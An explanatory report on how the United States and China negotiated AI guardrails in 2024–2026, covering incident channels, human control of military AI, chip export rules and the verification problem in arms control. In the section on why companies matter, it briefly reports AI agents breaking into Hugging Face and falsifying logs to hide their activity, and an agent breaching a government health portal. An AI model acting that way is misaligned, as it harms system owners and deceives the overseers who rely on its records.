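# How rival states negotiate limits on AI, and how they brief their allies on what AI can do

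## The parties, the subject of the talks and the basic terms

In negotiations on limits to artificial intelligence (AI), governments try to agree on what they will not build, what they will not do with the systems they have, and what they will tell one another about those systems. The main parties are the United States and China, whose companies make the most capable systems. The two countries compete over the technology while they discuss its dangers. Any agreement would also affect their allies, who seldom take part in the talks.

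On 20 November 2026, a day after he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump told reporters that the two of them would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Earlier the same week, his Commerce Department had tightened the export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, as *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the AI talks. He had also pushed for the chip rule for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

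In its documents, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The talks mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time.

### Kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is any agreed limit, duty or warning procedure that reduces danger from AI, whether or not it is legally binding. The term covers limits on the use and development of AI, and duties to inform.

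A limit on use restricts what a state or company may do with a system it already has. After the Shenzhen meeting, for example, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

A limit on development restricts what anyone may build or the means of building it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* discusses proposals for such limits, including caps on the computing power developers may use and on the use of AI to automate AI research. It separately discusses a rule that would require longer safety tests of finished models before release. Strictly speaking, that rule would limit release rather than development, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies.

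A duty to inform lets both sides build and use what they like but requires each to tell the other certain things. One example is the proposed incident channel between Washington and Beijing, a standing line on which one state would warn the other of a dangerous AI event. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American state broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous AI agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps) breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA also interviewed, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

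The American chip controls are not a guardrail in this sense. Washington imposes them without Chinese consent, and they restrain only one side.

### Forms of agreement and of talks

A treaty is binding under international law, and the US Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding, though a government that breaks one may lose trust and invite retaliation. Leaders can make such a commitment in an afternoon, which is one reason they often prefer it to a treaty.

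A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or an exchange of information, that does not limit forces but lowers the risk that states will misread each other. The promise to take it can be legally binding, as in a treaty, or only political. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not a treaty, European states, the United States and Canada promised to announce large military manoeuvres in advance. Most duties to share information about AI would be confidence-building measures, but a cap on computing power would not, because it limits what a party can build. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, used the term for the US–China dialogue itself, saying that talks could help each government understand the risks even if their rivalry left little room for more.

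Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, take place between governments. Bessent's meetings with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng are an example. Their agenda in Shenzhen covered safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times. In unofficial talks, or Track 2, experts such as academics and retired officials meet without authority to speak for their governments. They can try out ideas that no minister would yet propose, but their agreements don't commit anyone.

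After official talks, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout, and the two may differ. In its report on the Shenzhen meeting, quoted by Rediff, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording covers all AI, while Bessent's account, given in an interview rather than a formal readout, concerned military decisions.

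Human control is the requirement that a person, not an AI system, takes a given decision. Under such a rule, an AI system might pick out a radar station in satellite images, but an officer would decide whether to strike it. Governments and experts dispute what satisfies the requirement. For instance, an officer who has a few seconds to approve a long list of targets may not have really decided anything. Bessent gave two different standards. He said that humans should take part in any military decision, and also that AI should not act alone in major ones. An AI system that took a minor action alone would breach the first standard but not the second.

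### Who holds the models and the computing power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from a developer in the United States. The best-known US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China's developers include the large technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai.

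80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* points out that most of the Chinese companies, unlike their American rivals, give their best models away. They publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access through an interface they control.

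This difference affects what a guardrail can achieve. A company with a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the company permanently loses those options, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023.) Beijing could therefore agree to a limit on use but be unable to enforce it on foreigners who had already downloaded a Chinese model. Many of those foreigners are American. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the US economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

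The American lead over China is larger in compute than in models. Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States has about 16 times as much of it as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Under the chip rule of November 2026, suppliers need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide, as reported in Ukrainian in VOA's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

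However, compute does not translate directly into capability. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 took less than one eightieth as much computation to train, yet the two models score almost the same on Epoch's general index (147 and 148). Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and half a year of progress in methods separates the models. Even so, a negotiator who proposes a cap on compute has to account for how quickly developers become able to train more capable models with the same amount.

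Most American allies have no frontier model of their own. Their firms and ministries buy access from American companies or run open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Their governments' knowledge of the newest systems depends on what companies will show them and whether Washington restricts it. Britain has built a state institute to assess these systems itself. A minister describes its work as "working directly with developers to test leading systems" in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute therefore depends on access that developers can refuse.

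### How far China trails

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models come from capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. In UK AISI's "The Last Ones", the model must break into a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines by completing 32 steps in sequence. Its score is the number of steps it completes. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them all.

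Evaluators measure a gap in months by finding how much earlier a leading model reached the trailing model's score. UK AISI did this in July 2026 for two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Epoch AI does it with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a separate measure for cyber capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own set of tests. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg Intelligence report that compared scores rather than dates.

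| Source | Models compared | What the measure covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models | Cyber attack only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models of any country | General capability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models of any country | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
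| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | General capability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, test of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | General capability | About 8 months |
| The Business Times, October 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models | One public test, LiveBench | 3 per cent of the score |

The British estimate combines results from short cyber tasks and a long simulated attack. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models of four months before, and DeepSeek's model matched one released five months before it. On the long attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier, so the estimate's upper figure of seven months understates its lag there. UK AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it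 has fewer of them than short tasks. The number of completed steps also does not show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. The institute also warns against using its results to infer anything about capabilities other than cyber.

Its comparison also does not cover the newest American systems. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen, and the institute does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. The British institute and CAISI later tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. It did better than any earlier open-weight model but trailed the leading American ones by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models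 by a wide margin* reported. Four months is therefore probably too low an estimate of the gap in cyber capability at the end of 2026.

Epoch's four-month figure for open models compares them with closed models, but it can be mistaken for a comparison of China with the United States. The two comparisons overlap because the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. They still differ because some Chinese models are closed, including some of Alibaba's best.

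The gap between American and Chinese models looks smaller in percentages than in months. The 3 per cent figure comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4; only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' best models, and Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) based its headline on that finding. A difference of two or three points on one test is consistent with a lag of half a year, since leading models may take that long to gain the last few points.

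All these measures may also err in the same direction. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concluded that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The analysis acknowledges that its data are thin, and the private tests may overstate the gap somewhat because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts that degrade their performance.

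China's general lag behind the United States in AI is best summarized as roughly half a year, though it is somewhat longer on several measures. ChinaTalk puts it at 6 to 7 months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones, for example by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter controls could widen the gap to as much as nine months. Policymakers do not necessarily act on the measured gap. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington keep describing China as about to catch up, whatever the tests show, because they also count its electricity supply, its engineers and its success in selling AI products.

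### Why companies matter

In the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they bargained over. Contractors built them to order, the armed forces tested them, and each government could scrap any missile it had promised to give up. Frontier models, by contrast, belong to the companies that train them. Those companies also run most of the tests, many of them on versions no outsider has seen. American officials see a model before release largely because its developer agrees to show it. CAISI is the industry's main US government contact for testing, and the White House framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk is voluntary. That framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

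Beijing may have a firmer hold on its developers. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the release of open weights a deliberate Chinese strategy backed by state policy and capital. But this is an accusation by American legislators who want to curb the use of Chinese models, and it is little evidence of how much a Chinese ministry knows about a company's internal tests.

Companies are also often the first to learn of an incident. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The victim of such an intrusion may notice it early, but the developer has the records that show which model was responsible and what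 it had been told to do. Triolo therefore expects that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington and Beijing would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Without the domestic requirement, a government might not learn of the incidents it had promised to report.

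## What the United States and China have agreed since 2024, and what they withheld

Since 2024, the United States and China have mostly promised each other only to talk about AI, but they have gone further twice. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in any major military action, though the Chinese account of their meeting contains no such commitment. Neither government has accepted a limit on AI development, and Washington is not known to have offered to relax its chip controls in return for one.

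### Talks under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

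The Americans wanted to compare views of the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about Chinese misuse of the technology. They had told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over American technology controls. The Chinese delegation objected to those controls and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for making rules. The two sides published separate summaries of the talks and made no commitments. They held no second round before Biden left office.

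Two months later, on 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China had suspended separate consultations with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation. At the first round, in Washington the previous November, the American side had asked China to be more open about its growing arsenal and to discuss practical steps to reduce risk. Lin blamed the suspension on continued American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The State Department replied that China was copying Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes went on.

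The suspension did not affect the AI talks, but it showed that Beijing was willing to stop talks about a shared danger because of an unrelated dispute. Beijing may have given up little, since it had never wanted to discuss the size of its arsenal. Talks that China itself values might survive a similar dispute.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese Foreign Ministry and the White House reported this in nearly the same words, and both also included a call for states to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. American officials had sought such a statement from China since at least May, when the State Department urged China and Russia to match a pledge that the United States, Britain and France had already given. The nuclear consultations were still suspended when the leaders met.

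This was a political commitment with no provision for verification. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it left each side free to use AI in early warning or in choosing targets. However, because both governments published the sentence, neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

### From Busan to Beijing

Trump and Xi held the first summit of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Xi proposed a list of subjects for cooperation that included money laundering, AI and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) could not establish how the White House had responded. Many observers had expected Trump to approve sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's most powerful, but the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two leaders had not specifically discussed them.

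The main result was a trade truce that covered export controls. Washington put a one-year hold on a new rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. In return, Beijing suspended the export controls on rare earths that it had announced on 9 October. Manufacturers need these metals for magnets and electronics. The Trump administration had therefore shown that it would trade an export control for something it badly wanted, but it had not yet asked China for anything on AI that it valued as much.

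The two governments described the deal differently. NDTV's *Mismatch In US, China Statements After Xi-Trump Summit* reported that the White House claimed China would also in effect lift its older rare-earth controls, from 2022 and April 2025, but the Chinese statement did not mention this. The Diplomat noted that several informal deals had already collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about the terms. A year after Busan, Washington was still complaining that Beijing had not kept its promise on rare earths.

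During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. They set no date or agenda for the talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) highlights economic gains in its title and opens by saying that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity.

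Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that China was trying to extend its trade truce with the United States and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Fudan University (2026) published a more hopeful Chinese reading, that the Trump-Xi summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels would prove useful.

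Reuters first reported on 21 July that the two governments planned to hold the AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were expected to head the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining an advantage. They also predicted that Washington would keep tightening its controls on Chinese AI whatever the outcome of the talks.

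### The exchanges before the September summit

In the weeks before Xi's visit, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by distilling American models and threatened sanctions. Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI (NPR, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026).

Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on Sunday 20 September and again in Washington on 23 September. At the first meeting, they discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Bessent said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also attributes this request to the American side, and lists looser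 chip controls among Xi's main requests for the week.

China treated the exchange as part of the trade negotiations. On 24 September, Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said the two countries had held their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, led by Bessent and He Lifeng, and had discussed AI for the first time in those talks. Taiwan's United Daily News, which reported his remarks, said he gave no details of what the two sides had agreed. Bessent said that on 20 September China had also suggested a larger trade deal.

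This arrangement differs from the one in Geneva, where diplomats and security officials discussed AI separately from trade. It gives the AI talks senior negotiators who meet often and have both leaders' attention. But any trade dispute could also disrupt the AI talks, because the same people would have to keep discussing AI while threatening each other with tariffs.

Each leader also wanted something unrelated to AI. Trump wanted China to use its influence with Iran, and Xi wanted the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). Beijing had suspended the nuclear talks in 2024 over those arms sales.

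Trump and Xi took opposite public positions on AI on 24 September, the day they met. Trump wrote that morning that super intelligence would be a big subject of the talks, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that this was China's position too and that America's guardrail was its Department of Justice. Hours later, with Trump beside him, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Until then, they had not jointly addressed Silicon Valley's warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

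Trump had therefore ruled out new limits while his Treasury Secretary was proposing a warning mechanism. The two positions are compatible because a warning mechanism would create a duty to inform without limiting AI itself. Xi's statement was more favourable to limits, but it contained no commitment by China that an inspector could check.

### The two texts of September

The White House published its results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the evening of 25 September. A little over four hours later, the state news agency Xinhua posted the Chinese text, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), on its website. It lists eight points on which the leaders reached consensus. AI is the seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted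 the main American sentences word for word. Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* summarised the sentence on terminology, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted the passage on arms control.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both countries will call applicable technologies "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout, and no agreement on a name |
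| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it to exchange views on risks and benefits | The two sides "agreed to establish" it to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November this year" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump advocated negotiations among the United States, Russia and China | Absent from the eight points |

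The two texts match so closely on the dialogue and the channel that the negotiators probably agreed on the wording. Both also refer to the "next" round, which implies that both governments counted the September exchange between Bessent and He as the first. But each government published its own list, and they issued no joint statement.

The two governments promised only to exchange views, to do so again by a certain month, and to set up a channel. They did not limit any system or use of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that they had not made clear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

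The clearest disagreement was over what to call the technology. Trump wrote after the talks that Xi had seemed to like "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry, when asked, replied that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". The ministry thus politely avoided both adopting the term and contradicting Trump. As a result, the two governments now have a channel whose subject has a different name in each side's text.

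The two governments' accounts of the visit also differed on Taiwan. The Chinese Foreign Ministry raised it in its readout, but the White House left it out of its fact sheet, as Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported. The Chinese government also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but it listed this outside the eight points and did not connect it with AI.

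Trump agreed to a warning channel but still refused to slow AI development. On 26 September, the day after the summit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent described the dialogue's purpose more fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, nine days before Trump and Xi met again. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He repeated that they had agreed to a direct channel for alerting each other to serious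 incidents.

The exchange of testing methods was new, as neither government had mentioned it in its September text. Bessent called it an expectation rather than something China had accepted. It would be the first item in the record to concern what companies do internally before they release a model. But sharing a method does not oblige anyone to use it or to show the other side the results.

Bessent warned that the United States and China had differences and that their interests would not always coincide. In the same speech he promoted tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of American farm goods and a new board to discuss investment.

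### Four statements about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Four statements by different people underlie what later press reports often describe as a single agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. The statements support one another less well than the headlines suggest.

Bessent gave the most specific account in his CNBC interview the next day. Besides the two standards described in the previous section, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This third version is the narrowest because it covers only the launch of an operation and leaves open what AI may do afterwards. Bessent also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military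 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is accurate, Xi accepted a principle in 2026 that covers far more than nuclear weapons.

Trump, however, said that he and Xi "didn't get into definitions", so they may have approved the principle without settling what a "major" action is or how much a human has to do. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, gives the example of a commander, who might satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation once or might have to confirm each strike. The American government has not said which the rule requires.

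On 20 November, Trump separately promised "joint guardrails", which he did not connect with military decisions. The promise expressed an intention to agree on guardrails but did not establish any. He said super intelligence "may be too super", KJZZ reported. This was a change in his public position, since two months earlier he had wanted to leave the technology where it was. KJZZ put the change in the context of growing technical outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director.

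The fourth statement, the Chinese one, is Xinhua's report, quoted by Rediff, that Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's proposal, not as something the two men had agreed. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting used similar language and mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

At Lima in 2024, both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. On television in 2026, Bessent described a much broader commitment, while the Chinese government published a general aim that it had already stated in September. Beijing has not contradicted Bessent, but the public evidence does not show whether Beijing accepts his principle and prefers not to write it down, or thinks that Xi agreed to nothing beyond his usual formula. An official who had to rely on the understanding in a crisis would be safer assuming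 that only the nuclear commitment binds China politically.

No joint text from Shenzhen is known. Neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

It is also uncertain whether the dialogue formally met in November, as both governments had promised. The Los Angeles Times had reported an agenda for Bessent and He in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said in his speech that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" in the American text to mean the Shenzhen summit itself. AsiaOne's and KJZZ's reports on the summit describe the leaders' discussions but mention no separate session on AI. If the two governments count a conversation between the leaders as a round of the dialogue, they have kept their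 promise, but the promise then required much less than regular meetings of specialists.

### The chip rule of 16 November

The chip rule that the US Commerce Department issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting closes a gap that Chinese companies had used for years. They could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as a result, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

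Suppliers need a licence to rent out more than 12 million units of total processing performance from data centres anywhere in the world. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on, and the regulator adds it up over all the chips in a data centre or in several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, put the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. VOA's figure of roughly 330 chips probably refers to a newer generation, since 330 chips would reach the threshold if each were rated at about 36,000 units, compared with about 16,000 for an H100 or H200.

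The control can also apply to chips already installed. A foreign data centre needs an American licence to start renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

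BIS also claims that the renting had been illegal since October 2023, when it barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. Those words did not expressly cover rented computing power, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, written by lawyers, mocks the claim. The claim could also affect negotiations, because if Washington can read a new restriction back into an old rule, Beijing has reason to doubt any assurance about how far the controls will go.

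The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Bessent's department was therefore restricting China's access to computing power in the same week he was discussing AI safety with Chinese officials.

China did not cancel the meeting, which is some evidence that new pressure need not end the talks the way arms sales to Taiwan ended the nuclear consultations in 2024. But China had more to lose by walking out in November 2026 than in 2024, because it was hosting a summit of Pacific leaders and wanted an extension of the trade truce.

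### Chips as a bargaining counter

After Shenzhen, Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Trump likewise wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he said the Chinese would then make their own.

These licences are of doubtful value in a negotiation. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from Chinese customers, which he attributed to China's effort to build up its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If Beijing discourages its companies from buying the chips, Washington gains little by threatening to withhold them.

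China still wants the controls loosened. This was among Xi's main requests in September, and Chinese companies' demand for rented chips in Southeast Asia showed how much they wanted the better ones. A plausible explanation is that Beijing wants the most advanced chips and sees little point in depending on older ones. If so, China would accept a limit on AI only in return for a larger concession than the H200, and the Trump administration has given no sign of considering one. Bessent argued instead that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyber operations.

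The American government was divided on this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, and Bessent took a harder line. Trump acknowledged both views. The press release credits the Treasury even though BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which suggests that Lutnick's position did not prevail this time.

Bessent later played down his differences with Lutnick and said that everyone was committed to the president's instructions. Chinese negotiators have to judge how long that commitment will last before they make concessions in return for a promise about chips.

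### The trade truce and the summit in Miami

In September, Bessent and He agreed to extend the truce concluded in Busan by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The extension kept tariffs and rare earths under negotiation while the AI dialogue began. The two countries have also proposed cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, but they did not complete the cuts in Shenzhen.

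Neither government has publicly made its AI commitments depend on any of this. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding, which suggests that he wants to keep the two separate. But the negotiators and the calendar are the same. If the truce failed in January, the AI talks would lose the framework China has placed them in, and the governments have not announced another.

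The dispute over export controls continued after Shenzhen. In a joint advisory, the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Trade Representative warned companies about new Chinese regulations. Under some of these, a company that complied with American sanctions or export controls could have its assets in China confiscated, and China might stop some executives and employees from entering or leaving the country. The Chinese Commerce Ministry responded in early December by accusing Washington of smearing China's business environment and of a double standard, given America's own years of export controls and sanctions. It called on the United States to end unilateral restrictions, according to Sky News Arabia.

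China can therefore apply pressure too. The American controls work only if companies obey them, and under the Chinese regulations, China could punish a company with assets in the country for obeying.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), American planners had treated the summit as a backdrop for a meeting with Xi since at least July and had reduced the rest of its agenda. Reuters, in the report AsiaOne carried, expected the two leaders to discuss there the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the truce. Neither government has announced that it will present the text of a joint AI guardrail.

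## Deciding whether a limit can hold between rivals

Two governments can both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still fail to agree on it, because each doubts it would notice the other cheating. Inspections could remove that doubt, but inspectors also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

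Fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements are rare, since a state with nothing to hide could let its rival inspect it. One theory explains why even an honest state may refuse.

### A worked example

Suppose two states are considering a limit on AI, and each values the possible outcomes as follows. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

| Outcome for one state | Value |
|---|---|
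| Both states keep the limit | 3 |
| It cheats and the other state does not notice | 5 |
| The two states race, including after one catches the other cheating | 1 |

If p is the probability of catching a cheater, cheating is worth 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) on average, which equals 5 − 4p. Keeping the limit is worth 3. A state therefore does at least as well by keeping the limit if p is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

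Inspections also expose some of each state's secrets. If each state loses c from this exposure, keeping the limit is worth 3 − c and racing is still worth 1, so neither state will sign unless c is 2 or less. A cheater under inspection exposes the same secrets as an honest state, so the loss does not change the required probability of 0.5.

Now suppose that undetected cheating is worth 9, perhaps because a secretly trained model would bring a decisive military advantage. The required probability of detection rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, but the most either state is willing to lose in secrets is still 2. If inspections expose secrets worth three times the probability of detection they achieve, raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the loss from 1.5, which both states would accept, to 2.25, at which both would rather race.

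Better spying can save the agreement. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and intercepts a state uses to monitor another state from outside that state's territory. If these already gave a 0.4 chance of catching a cheater, inspectors would have to supply only the remaining 0.35, at a cost of 1.05.

As long as restraint is worth more than a race, the required probability stays below 1, however large the temptation. Some agreement would therefore always be possible if inspections exposed no secrets. Coe and Vaynman prove the same result in a fuller model. With perfect monitoring, a state learns at once if its rival breaks an agreement and can respond as well as it could have without the agreement. So the possibility of a sudden breakthrough in AI does not by itself rule out a limit, and the obstacle is how much each side would have to reveal.

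### The formal model and what the example leaves out

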